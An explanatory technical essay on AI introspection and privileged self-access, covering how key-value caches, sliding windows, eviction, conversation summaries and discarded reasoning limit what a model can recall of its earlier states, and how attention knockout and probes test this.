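Philosophers call a way of knowing one's own mental states that others do not have privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can recognise without watching their own behaviour. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue that introspection in AI should require something similar. They describe a person who wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone else used on them, and correctly concludes that they have a fever. The person's temperature caused this accurate report, but anyone could have read the thermometer. On their definition, a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less.

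They tested the temperature case on four models from OpenAI and Google, all released by mid-2025. In the first study, the models wrote a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence and then judged their own temperature. They nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting was. In the second study, other models judged the temperature behind the same sentences from the prompt and the text. The models that wrote the sentences were no more accurate than the other models, and neither group did better than guessing.

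The architecture alone did not guarantee that result. At a temperature of 1, the program picks "lizard" once for every 80 times it picks "dog". At 0.5 it does so once for every 6,400 times, and at 2 once for about every 9, so a "lizard" is strong evidence of a high temperature. That inference depends on how unlikely the word was for this particular model. The model's own layers compute this, while an outsider using a different model has to estimate it. The experiments suggest that these four models did not use this advantage, at least when answering in this way.

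The model loses this advantage over an observer who has its weights. That observer can rebuild the cache from the text and also see what the model discards, including the attention weights and the exact 35% for "puppy", while the model can use only whatever trace its attention can read. The model may still need less computation, which matters under Song and colleagues' definition. With 1,000 tokens already in the cache, a 20-token answer needs 20 new positions, while an observer who starts from the text has to process all 1,000 first. But if the server has deleted the cache, the model has to process them again too. By this measure, a model could lose the ability to introspect because a server freed some memory, even if its answers stayed the same. It seems more reasonable to count that processing for both sides and ask whether the model's report beats a probe or another model that gets the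 same data.

There is some evidence that a model sometimes consults its own internal states. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that Binder and colleagues found that a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Comșa and Shanahan note that the effect was small and held only for short tasks. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) gives another explanation, which is that two models with different training data may differ enough that each predicts itself better than the other can, without consulting any internal state.

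It is still an open question whether models without special training have privileged access. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports that its results neither support nor rule this out, and proposes testing it by training a separate model to predict the first model's answers. This would compare the model with an outsider that works from its behaviour, but would not affect what someone with the weights could learn.

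### When the text does not fix the cache

In practice, the same text does not always give exactly the same numbers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services can answer the same question differently even at temperature 0, where the program always takes the most likely token. The lab attributes this to batch size, the number of requests a server handles together, which varies with how busy the server is. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) adds that different batch sizes split long sums into different pieces, which changes the rounding. Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is a set of operations that give the same result for any batch size.

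Rounding can leave a faint trace of whether the model generated a word or the word was pasted in. Generated and pasted words reach the cache by different routes, so the rounding can differ. According to Chodavarapu and Xu, these errors stay in the stored keys and values, and in models where groups of heads share keys and values, a single error reaches every head in the group. They report a mean relative error of about 0.036%, regardless of the text's length.

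A model probably cannot use this trace. The rounding also depends on the batch size, and a service that has dropped the cache between turns processes the model's own earlier words in one pass, as it would a prefill. Ordinary training processes whole texts in parallel, so it gives the model little chance to learn the difference.

A larger exception arises when a service switches models mid-conversation. *A Universal Context-Reuse Layer for Cross-Model KV Sharing* (2026) defines the cache $KV_M$ for a particular model $M$, because different weights turn the same text into different keys and values. Normally the new model builds its own cache from the text. If the user then asks why "lizard" appeared earlier, the new model can read only what it computed while processing the text. If it finds "lizard" unlikely, that reflects its own expectations, and the earlier model may have found the word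 natural. Updating the weights during a conversation has the same effect on a smaller scale.

Researchers can change a model's internal vectors or its stored keys and values directly, so that the text no longer determines the cache and a reader of the text cannot infer the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) injected a known representation into a model and measured how the model's reports about itself changed. If the model correctly names the injected content before any of its own words reveal it, it cannot have inferred the answer from the text.

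## Checking whether the earlier entries are still there

Many systems do not keep a cache entry for every token, so the entry that a question depends on may be missing even when the text completely determines the cache. A test of whether a model recalls what it computed at an earlier position should therefore first check whether that position still has an entry, and in which layers.

How an entry was removed also matters. Some software deletes old keys and values and leaves the rest of the cache unchanged. The remaining entries may still hold some information from the deleted ones, because the model computed them before those were removed. Other software deletes part of the text and rebuilds the cache from what is left, which removes those indirect traces too.

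### Layers that read only a recent window

In a sliding-window layer, each position reads only the last $W$ positions, including its own, so the software can drop older entries from that layer's cache. Mistral 7B uses sliding windows in every layer. Hybrid models mix different kinds of layers. *Thinking Outside the Box* (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026) reports that Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model Meta released in August 2026, repeats a pattern of three layers with a 2,048-token window and one layer with full attention. In that model, a later token can directly read a word 5,000 tokens back only in every fourth layer. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H replaces most of its attention layers with Mamba layers, which update a fixed-size state at every token and keep no separate entry for each position. A later token can look up an individual earlier position only in the few remaining attention layers.

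Information can travel further than one window if positions in between relay it. Suppose $W = 3$. In layer 1, position 3 reads position 1 and adds what it finds to its own residual stream. In layer 2, position 5 reads position 3, whose entry now reflects position 1. Position 5 therefore depends on position 1 without ever having read it. Let $R_l$ be the greatest distance from which information can arrive after $l$ layers. Each layer adds at most $W-1$ positions:

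$$R_0 = 0, \qquad R_{l+1} = R_l + (W-1), \qquad \text{so} \qquad R_L = L(W-1)$$

For a model with 32 layers and a window of 512, the limit is 32 × 511 = 16,352 positions. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, write this limit as $L(W-1)+1$ because they also count the current position.

That limit applies to information that is in the stream from the start, such as which word is at a position. A result that the model completes in layer 24 has only 8 layers left to relay it, so it can travel at most 4,088 positions, and one from layer 31 can travel only 511. In a model with windows in every layer, a trace of a runner-up such as "puppy" that forms in a high layer therefore can't travel nearly as far as information about the words around it.

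### Evicting and merging entries

Serving software can also limit an ordinary model's cache by evicting (deleting) the entries it predicts will matter least. Bui, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Cache What Lasts*, describe eviction as a switch on each entry that goes from 1 to 0 and never back. The softmax then runs over the remaining entries. In the earlier example, the position of "a" gave "Fido" a weight of 0.67, "is" 0.09 and itself 0.24. If the software had already evicted "Fido", the weights would be 0.27 for "is" and 0.73 for "a". Because these still sum to 1, the head returns a full-strength output made up of the wrong values, and nothing in that output shows that an entry is missing.

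This also helps explain why deleting the oldest entries can damage a model. A head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when no entry is useful to it, and models tend to put a large share of the weight on the first few tokens of a text, which researchers call attention sinks. DeLise and Cromelin describe StreamingLLM, a method that prevents most of the damage by keeping the entries of several initial tokens as well as the recent window. So if a sink's entry is still in the cache, that is only weak evidence that later tokens use the information it holds about the text.

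Other methods choose which entries to keep by how much attention they have received so far. Bui and colleagues argue that past attention is a poor guide in long texts, because a fact that no query has needed yet may become crucial later. A distracting passage can also draw attention away from that fact long enough for the software to evict it. Their method, TRIM-KV, trains a small gate that gives the token at position $i$ a score $\beta$ between 0 and 1 when the model processes it. By position $t$ the score has decayed to $\beta^{t-i}$, and the software evicts the entries with the lowest scores first. After 500 tokens, a score that started at 0.999 has fallen to about 0.61, and one that started at 0.99 has fallen to less than 0.01.

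The gate scores each layer and head separately, so in a model like Llama 3.1 8B a position could keep its entry in some of the 256 key-value heads and lose it in others. In the experiments, the gates tended to give high scores to opening tokens and problem descriptions and low scores to less meaningful punctuation. This makes unspoken alternatives harder to recover. The trace of "puppy" forms at "a", and such a method would probably evict an article early.

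Some research designs merge old entries instead of deleting them. *Tensor Cache* (2026) keeps recent entries intact and adds each older key-value pair to a single matrix per head. A later query gets a sum of all the old values, weighted by how well their keys match and how recently they entered the matrix. *Key-Value Means* (Goldstein, Singhal and Cheah, 2026) adds each older token to the stored row with the most similar key. In one version, the number of rows is 16 times the square root of the text's length, so 65,536 tokens share 4,096 rows, an average of 16 tokens per row. In both designs, a later token can still read information from an old position, but only mixed with information from other positions.

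### A secret code pushed out of the cache

DeLise and Cromelin tested how much information survives the loss of its original entry. They ran five models with a rolling cache of 512 positions, which drops the oldest position whenever it adds a new one. The models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer, whose full-attention layers they also cut to 512 positions. None of the models had extra training for the task.

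A typical prompt gave a secret code, such as "ER", continued with filler about trees, roads and weather, and ended by asking for the code. The length of the filler determined how far back the code lay. DeLise and Cromelin then compared the model's scores for four possible codes, each a single token that the question did not list. An answer was correct if the right code scored highest, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. There were three conditions:

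- With the **rolling cache**, the model processed the whole prompt in order and the software kept only the newest 512 entries.
- With the **last window**, the model received only the final 512 tokens and computed their entries from scratch.
- With the **full prompt**, the model processed everything under its normal attention rules.

When the code lay one position before the last window, all five models found it in every trial with the rolling cache, compared with an average of 24.4% in the last-window condition. They did not need a relay, because the software drops an entry only after it has processed the new token, so the final token of the prompt could still read the code directly. When the code was one position further back, its entry was dropped one step too early for the final token to read it, and the models' results differed. A second experiment used a longer phrase to introduce the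 code and placed the code up to ten positions past the edge of the window.

| Model | Sliding windows in its design | Entry gone by one step | Longer phrase, entry gone by one step | Longer phrase, ten positions past the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | No | 32% | 30% | Near chance |
| Qwen2.5 3B | No | 47% | 35% | Near chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 82% | 79% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | Yes | 97% | 95% | 89% |
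| Muse Glimmer 30B | Yes, in three of every four layers | 100% | 98% | 96% |

Each figure comes from 100 trials, so the 32% for the smallest model is hard to distinguish from chance. The others in that column are well above chance. With the full prompt, accuracy was near perfect at every distance.

Since the code's entry was gone, the correct answers had to come from entries at later positions. Some later token had attended to the code's entry before the software dropped it, so that token's own entries in higher layers contained information about the code. The final token could get the code from those entries, which were still in the cache.

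In the short-distance tests, the question's own tokens may have passed the code along. "Question: What is the secret code? Answer:" takes about ten tokens. When the entry was gone by one step, every one of them except the last had been able to read the code directly. Two of these, the question mark and "Answer", came after the words that identify what to look for. These results show that a token can pass on something it has just looked up, but they are weaker evidence that the model had already spread the code through the filler before the question came.

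In a third experiment, the code was out of reach before the question began. The prompt first announced that the secret would be the value after a certain marker. The marker and code appeared 32 to 1,024 filler tokens later, and the code was 32 to 256 positions past the edge of the last window. When the gap between announcement and code was shorter than the window, Glimmer averaged 95.4% and Mistral 54.2%. When the gap was 512 tokens or more, the announcement had left the cache by the time the code arrived, and they averaged 62.9% and 39.9%. The other three models stayed close to chance at the longer gaps. Glimmer, at least, can retain a code across hundreds of tokens through entries it computed before the question appeared.

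The gap between the rolling cache and the last window also shows that a rolling cache depends on the whole prefix and the rule for dropping entries, not just on the tokens still in it. Take two prompts that differ only in the code and end with the same 512 tokens. If the model processed only those tokens, it would produce identical caches for both prompts. The rolling caches differ because the model computed their entries while earlier text was still available. A server that deletes a rolling cache and rebuilds it from the last 512 tokens therefore loses information about the earlier text. For the same reason, an observer who sees only those tokens cannot work out everything the model can still read from the rolling cache.

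These results cover only cases where the code was at most 256 positions past the edge, a small fraction of the distance that $L(W-1)$ allows. Choosing among four answers takes only 2 bits, so the model could answer correctly from a trace too faint for it to write out the code. A wrong answer doesn't show that the code was absent, because an entry may hold information that the model cannot use for this question. DeLise and Cromelin measured only answers, so the results do not show which entries carried the code.

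The two models that did best are the ones with sliding windows in their published designs. A model trained with windows may learn to relay information forward, since that is its only way to use anything older than the window. But the models also differ in size, training data and numerical precision, and Glimmer ran on weights compressed to 4 bits. Size alone does not explain the ranking, because Mistral 7B did better than the slightly larger Llama. DeLise and Cromelin propose training matched models with and without a rolling cache, which would test whether windows are the cause.

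### Replacing old text with a summary

Commercial services usually shorten long conversations by changing the text. In the simplest scheme in Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the developer's software condenses the whole conversation into one message, and the next request contains only that summary and the new instruction. The model builds a new cache from this request, so later tokens have access to the summary and what the model computes while reading it, but not to anything computed at the original positions. If the model that held the conversation writes the summary, it can still read the old cache while writing, so information about its earlier internal states could survive if the model puts it into words then.

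OpenAI and xAI offer versions in which users can't read the summary. OpenAI replaces the history with an encrypted item that carries "key prior state and reasoning" forward in fewer tokens. In xAI's *Advanced API Usage*, a similar item becomes the new start of the conversation. A user who asks such a model about an early turn therefore has little way to judge whether the answer comes from a record or a guess.

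Services can also remove selected passages. Agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools, accumulate long file contents and search results. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a setting that replaces the oldest of these results with placeholder text, which Anthropic says invalidates the saved cache. The model's later remarks about a file keep their wording, but their keys and values are recomputed without the file. Unlike the secret code, the file then affects those keys and values only through the wording of the remarks.

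### Removing earlier reasoning

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but only some can read it in later turns. Anthropic's *Thinking* lists which Claude models keep it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, written when GPT-5.5 was current, describes discarding the reasoning between turns. OpenAI has since added a setting that shows a model its reasoning from all earlier turns. Only GPT-5.6 and newer models support it, according to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models follow the older rule, described in OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

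| Models | Reasoning from earlier turns |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models | Stays by default |
| Older Claude models | The service strips it when the user sends a new message |
| GPT-5.6 and newer | Can stay, depending on the settings |
| GPT-5.5 | The service discards it between turns but can keep it during a series of tool calls |
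| gpt-oss | The software should drop it after a final answer and keep it during tool calls |

Suppose a model reasons that both "dog" and "puppy" would fit, answers "dog", and is asked in the next turn which other word it considered. A model that keeps its reasoning can read "puppy" in the text. An older Claude model processes the conversation without that reasoning, so it also recomputes the cache entry at "dog", with the word now directly after the question. If it answers "puppy", that answer is a new inference, even though the model wrote the word in its earlier reasoning.

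Keeping a model's reasoning visibly changes its behaviour. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes running GPT-5.6 Sol on unfamiliar games with its reasoning retained. The model spent less time thinking before each move, because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch, and it learned better and followed a strategy more consistently.

A conversation can lose its reasoning even on a model that normally keeps it. A developer can turn on a setting that clears it, and on some recent Claude models, editing an earlier message makes the service reject or drop the reasoning after it. Switching models can have the same effect. For example, Anthropic's service lets Claude Opus 5.5 read the reasoning of Opus 5 but drops that of Fable 5.1. Users cannot tell from the screen whether any of this has happened, because Anthropic shows them at most a summary of the reasoning,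 written by a different model. The model itself reads the full version if the service has kept it.

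## Blocking attention to find which earlier positions are used

A cache entry may have no effect on what the model writes. To test whether a later token uses an entry, researchers block that token's attention to it and measure how much the output changes. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method, called attention knockout, to study how models recall facts. The idea comes from genetics, where researchers disable a gene to learn what it does.

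### One prompt, band by band

Consider the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which a model that knows the company continues with "Apple". Assume that each word is one token. The experimenter first runs the model as usual and records the probability of "Apple". The next step is to choose a reading position, which here is "by" because the model predicts the next token there. The experimenter also chooses a set $H$ of earlier positions to hide, such as "Beats" and "Music", and a band of neighbouring layers. In every head of every layer in the band, the software then changes the attention scores of the reading position $i$ before the softmax:

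$$\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} \;\longrightarrow\; -\infty \qquad \text{for every } j \in H$$

The softmax then gives the hidden positions a weight of zero and scales up the others, as it does when software evicts an entry. The result of the experiment is the relative change in the answer's probability:

$$\Delta = \frac{p_{\text{blocked}} - p_{\text{normal}}}{p_{\text{normal}}}$$

Blocking attention removes nothing from the cache. The position of "by" can still attend to "Beats" and "Music" in layers outside the blocked band, and the positions of "is" and "owned" can attend to them in every layer.

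Making the change before the softmax keeps the head's output at full strength. In the earlier example, setting the weight of "Fido" to zero after the softmax would leave only the weights of 0.09 and 0.24, reducing the output to a third of its normal strength. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025), which adapts the method to Mamba models, describes the original procedure as zeroing the weights, although the formula of Geva and colleagues changes the scores. Anyone comparing figures from two studies should check which version each one used.

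The experimenter then moves the band up through the model and repeats the measurement at each depth. Suppose that "Apple" normally has a probability of 50% and that this prompt behaves like the average in the 2023 experiments, though a single prompt can differ. With the band in the lower layers, hiding "is owned" reduces the probability by at most 35% to 45%, to around 30%. With the band in the middle and upper layers, hiding "Beats Music" reduces it by up to 60%, to 20%. So "by" takes in information about the relation, ownership, in the lower layers and information about the company in the middle and upper layers.

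### What the method showed about factual recall

Those averages come from two older models, the 48-layer version of GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. For each model, Geva and colleagues collected about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. They hid the subject, the other words and the last position in separate runs. The bands were 9 layers wide in GPT-2 and 5 in GPT-J, a little under a fifth of each model's layers. In both models, information about the relation ("is owned") reached the last position before information about the subject. Information about the subject arrived at the same depths whether or not the subject came first in the sentence.

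This order makes sense if the last position works out what the prompt asks for before looking up the answer at the subject's position. Further experiments suggest that the subject's position holds more than the subject's name. Geva and colleagues converted the internal vectors at the last subject token into scores for vocabulary words, as the model does after its last layer. In the middle and upper layers, close to half of the 50 top-scoring words were related to the subject. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's list included "Marvel" and "Stark". Cancelling the output of ten consecutive early MLPs at that position reduced the share of related words by about 88%, while cancelling attention there reduced it by less than 30%.

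Geva and colleagues then replaced the subject's vectors that attention reads in higher layers with those from lower layers, where the model had added fewer of these associations. Attention produced the right answer up to 50% less often. This is good evidence that the model uses at a later token a result it worked out at an earlier position, since the name alone was already available in the lower layers. Converting vectors into vocabulary words is only approximate, but this experiment does not depend on the list of related words.

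*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard account of factual recall as a similar sequence. It also reports that later studies found several mechanisms whose contributions add up, so recall probably involves more than a single lookup.

### Larger models

Vision-language models process an image as a long run of tokens in the same sequence as the text. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) used knockout to investigate why these models tend to answer worse when the question comes before the image. They tested Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B on 250 yes/no items and blocked attention from the answer position in all 36 layers. As a control, they hid a random stretch of text of the same length.

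| Hidden from the answer position | Question before image | Question after image |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (accuracy) | 57.6% | 58.8% |
| Question | +0.4 points | −5.6 points |
| Image | −9.6 points | 0.0 points |
| Random text | +0.4 points | −0.8 points |

The answer position relied directly on the question when the question was nearby, and on the image when the question was far away. The effects are small in absolute terms, since 5.6 points is a net loss of 14 answers out of 250. But guessing would get about half the items right, so the model was only 8.8 points above chance. The control supports the result by showing that blocking a stretch of text does not by itself reduce accuracy.

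*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applied masking to a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. The model multiplies four-digit numbers more accurately when meaningless filler, such as counting, comes before the answer. This gain remained when all the earlier text was hidden from the filler, though it should have disappeared if the model were using the filler positions to work on the problem. In one variant, preventing the filler tokens from attending to each other reduced accuracy more than hiding the question from them. That suggests the filler positions build on one another, but it doesn't show what they contribute.

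### Which reasoning steps later steps depend on

When a model writes out its reasoning, a later step may depend on only a few of the earlier ones. Attention weights can suggest which ones, but a large weight does not by itself show that the model needs what is stored at that position. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) examined three smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and found that answer tokens attend substantially to the reasoning, but also noticeably to the first token of the text, which is an attention sink.

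*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much later sentences depend on earlier ones by blocking attention. The study used 20 solutions to ten hard mathematics problems, averaging 144 sentences each, written by a 14-billion-parameter model of the same R1-trained kind. Bogdan and colleagues hid one sentence at a time from every later token, in all layers and heads, and left the later text unchanged. At each later token, they compared the next-token probabilities with and without the block using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. They averaged the logarithm of this divergence over each later sentence's tokens to measure that sentence's dependence on the hidden one.

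One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first proposed 20, because each of the five digits takes four bits. It then proposed a check, converted the number to decimal (419,430), and got 19. After rechecking its arithmetic, it attributed the discrepancy to a leading zero counted in the first answer. Some peaks in the blocking results match these steps. Blocking attention to the sentence that proposed the check had a marked effect on a sentence about the discrepancy, 31 sentences later, and on the final explanation. Blocking attention to the sentence with the decimal value affected the later sentences that verified it, even though the number had appeared again in between.

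Because the later text stays fixed, its words can still carry what the model took from the hidden sentence when it wrote them. The method therefore measures what a later sentence needs from the hidden sentence beyond what the text in between repeats. Bogdan and colleagues also point out that the model never encounters text with an unreadable sentence in normal use, so the block could disturb it in ways unrelated to the sentence's content.

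To check this, Bogdan and colleagues compared the results with resampling, which needs no masking. The model rewrites the solution 100 times from a given sentence onward, and the experimenter compares the continuations that keep the sentence with those that replace it with a different one. The two methods' results were positively correlated for 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, since resampling is noisy and also counts indirect effects. Still, the two rankings share only about 4% of their variation, or 12% for nearby sentences, so a single link found by blocking needs support from other evidence. Resampling also suggested that sentences that set out a plan or express doubt influence the final answer more than sentences that carry out calculations.

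The first word of a solution may also have a lasting influence. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) compared two solutions to the same arithmetic question, one beginning with "First" and the other with "Okay". The "First" solution went straight to the answer, while the "Okay" solution checked its result repeatedly. Hiding the first token from positions the researchers classed as sensitive made the two solutions more similar in length and wording. As a control, they also hid it from positions at regular intervals. On logic problems, hiding it from the sensitive positions reduced the difference in length more than the control did. On programming problems, the control did better in two of the three models, so the evidence there that the sensitive positions were special is weak.

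### Information that has already moved

A knockout can leave the output unchanged because a position in between has relayed the information. If the experimenter hides only "Beats" from "by", information about "Beats" can still reach "by" through "Music". Geva and colleagues tested this by hiding all subject positions but one. The prediction usually survived when the last subject token was visible, but its probability typically fell by 50% to 100% when only an earlier subject token was visible. Someone who hid only the first word of the subject could wrongly conclude that the model ignored that word.

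The same thing probably explains part of the result for the vision model. When the question came before the image, hiding the question from the answer position did not hurt performance, but the question had already affected the image tokens. In a test with one image and two questions, the vectors at the image positions differed between the questions only when the question came first, because image tokens cannot read a question that comes after them. So the answer position could still have picked up some information about the question from the image tokens.

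Blocking attention in a few layers leaves a similar gap, because information gets through if the model has copied it to the reading position in a layer below the blocked ones. Geva and colleagues blocked several neighbouring layers at once to reduce this leakage, but acknowledge that this does not eliminate it.

To test whether other tokens relay information from the original position, researchers can hide the position from them too and see whether the drop grows. When Abhinandan and colleagues extended the block to all the tokens after the question, hiding the image caused a drop of 20.4 points instead of 9.6. They treat the wider block only as supporting evidence because its results were less clean. Hiding a position from every later token in all layers, as in the reasoning experiments, blocks all internal routes from it but also disturbs the model more.

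### Heads and neurons that offset a block

Other parts of the model can make up for what a block removes. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that disabling one attention layer during factual recall caused another attention layer to have a larger effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this head by head in Pythia-1B, on a million tokens of its training data. It found some repair for many heads in the later layers, but the repair was imperfect.

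Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of the parts that seem to compensate for a disabled component were active all along, rather than reserves that switch on when something breaks. Suppose a head adds 4 to the score of "Apple" and a neuron in a later layer responds to the head's signal by subtracting 2, for a net contribution of 2. Disabling the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the score falls by 2 instead of 4. The neuron seems to make up for 2 of the lost points, but it has only stopped responding to a signal that is no longer there.

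Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried between 53% and 57% of the effect on the verdict. They changed the strength of that signal in steps, and measured how much each of 81 components in later layers contributed at each step. A reserve that switches on should stay level until the signal gets weak enough and then rise. A standing opponent should change in proportion to the signal:

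$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $E_r$ is the contribution of component $r$, and $\text{own}_r$ is the part that does not depend on the main signal. The strength $\lambda$ is 1 in the normal run and 0 when the signal no longer distinguishes true from false. A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that the component opposes the signal. Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at strengths in between fairly well.

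The proportion of opponents may not generalise, because Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsity. They also studied only one task and one answer position, and they disabled neurons rather than attention between positions. The straight-line fit is still good evidence against switching on, at least in these models.

A small drop after a knockout does not prove that the hidden position contributed little. The experimenter can check by measuring what the later heads and MLPs add in the normal run and in the blocked run. If one of them worked against the answer in the normal run but not in the blocked run, the drop understates the position's direct contribution. Weakening the signal gradually, as Ahmad and colleagues did, distinguishes a component that was already working against the answer from a backup that contributes only when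 the signal is weakened.

When the experimenter disables heads instead of positions, it also helps to disable many together. Bogdan and colleagues identified heads that focus on particular earlier sentences and removed them from a 14-billion-parameter model. The model's normal accuracy was 64.1%. Removing 128 of its 1,920 heads made no significant difference, so that test alone gave no evidence that these heads mattered more than others. Removing 512 lowered accuracy to 27.7%, compared with 37.3% when they removed the same number of other heads in the same layers.

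### Damage from hiding the first token

Hiding the first token can change the output a lot even if the model needed no information from it. This token is usually an attention sink, and without it each head has to spread a large share of its attention over positions it would normally almost ignore.

Geva and colleagues noticed that hiding the first position usually caused a large drop regardless of which word was there. Because the subject often comes first, as in "Beats Music is owned by", they repeated their main experiment with the first position always visible. The largest drop from hiding the subject shrank from 60% to 40%, so about a third of it came from the first position. In GPT-J, the steady 20% drop from hiding the other words in layers 5 to 20 shrank to less than 5%. The peaks for the relation and the subject remained at different depths, so the main finding held.

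Leaving the first position visible is therefore a useful check for any knockout. Hiding a random span of the same length is another, but the random span has to resemble the real one. If only the real span includes the first token, the control won't reveal this kind of damage.

### The choice of layer band

Blocking a narrow band of layers can miss a real dependence because the reading position can pick up the information in a neighbouring layer instead. When Geva and colleagues blocked one layer of GPT-2 at a time, hiding the relation made no noticeable difference, but it did when they blocked wider bands. Blocking a very wide band makes the drop larger but gives little evidence of where the transfer happens, and it may prevent the model from processing the sentence properly.

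Geva and colleagues tried blocking attention across 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers at a time. Except in the single-layer case in GPT-2, the effects of blocking attention to the relation and to the subject peaked in the same order. A result that appears at only one width deserves suspicion, so repeating the test at several widths is the basic check.

The right depth to block also varies between models. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the experiment with English and non-English prompts and found that information about both the subject and the relation reached the last position in layers 10 to 20. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen models, unlike in GPT-2, early attention layers contribute more to recall at the last subject token than the MLPs do. A band copied from the GPT-2 results could easily miss the relevant layers in another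 model, so it is safer to move the band through every layer of each new model.

### Which level a knockout can establish

If hiding a position changes the output, and the checks above rule out general damage, the model *used* something stored there. This also establishes the other two levels, that the information was *present* and *readable* at that position in those layers.

A knockout that changes nothing establishes much less than one that changes the output. Finding no effect on one question doesn't show that the blocked entry is empty or that later attention could never read it. The information may have arrived through another position, or a component that normally counteracts it may have offset its removal. The entry may also hold information that the prompt doesn't require. For example, GPT-2's entries at "Iron Man" contain associations with both "Marvel" and "Stark", but a question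 about the publisher may need only one of them.

Knockout can show that a model's answer depended on an earlier position, but not that the model correctly reported an earlier state. Suppose the model names "puppy" as the word that nearly appeared instead of "dog". The experimenter then hides the position of "a" from all later tokens, and "puppy" becomes less likely. The answer therefore depended on something stored at "a", but this could equally be a trace of the runner-up, the fact that a noun should follow, or information about Fido gathered at "a". To tell these apart, an experimenter could train a probe to read the runner-up from the entry at "a", or replace the entry's keys and values with ones from another run, as Qin and colleagues did for family relationships.

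## Decoding what earlier positions hold about later words

To find out whether the position of "a" holds a trace of "puppy", an experimenter can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off a model's internal vectors. The experimenter runs the model on a few thousand texts and saves one vector from each, always from the same layer and the same kind of position. The experimenter also records which word came second there. The probe learns from most of these pairs, and its score is how often it names the right word on the remaining texts. The usual probe is linear:

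$$f(h) = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Here $h$ is the saved vector, and $W$ and $b$ are the numbers the probe learns. A more powerful probe might score higher, but it could also compute the answer itself from other information in the vector. A linear probe can only pick out directions, as a value matrix does, so its success suggests that a later attention head could read the property too.

Most probes read the residual stream rather than the cache, so their results don't show exactly what the cache holds. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe could succeed by using a direction that the layer's value matrix ignores. A probe on the last layer's output reads a vector that never enters the cache. Training the probe on the stored keys and values avoids both problems.

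A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The experimenter trained the probe to extract the runner-up, and the model may have no attention head that does the same. A failed probe is also only weak evidence that the information is absent, since a vector can hold information in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

### Controls for a probe

The text determines the cache, so an ideal decoder given only the text would do as well as any probe. Controls therefore test whether a property is easier to extract from the internal vectors than from the words.

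A bag-of-words baseline is a similar classifier that receives only a count of each word in the prefix. If it names the runner-up as often as the probe does, the probe may be picking up little more than the words, since "Fido" alone makes "puppy" a good guess. A shuffled-label task retrains the probe on randomly assigned labels. If the new probe still beats chance on unseen texts, the set-up has a flaw, such as the same text appearing in both training and testing. A stricter version gives each word a random label that stays the same throughout. A probe can get these labels right only by recognising the word and memorising its label, so a high score on this task makes a high score on the real one less impressive.

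Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used ordinary text as a control for probes that looked for rhymes. Probes trained to predict the word eight positions ahead in this text did no better than guesses based on word frequency alone, at any layer of the three models they tested. In rhyming couplets, however, a probe at the line break could often predict the rhyme word, which came eight tokens later on average, so a general ability to predict distant words does not explain the rhyme result.

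### One vector, several words ahead

In ordinary text, a model's internal vectors often contain information about the word after next. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested this in GPT-J, which continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They took the vector at "in" from one layer and inserted it at the last position of an unrelated text. They then supplied "New" and checked whether the model predicted "York".

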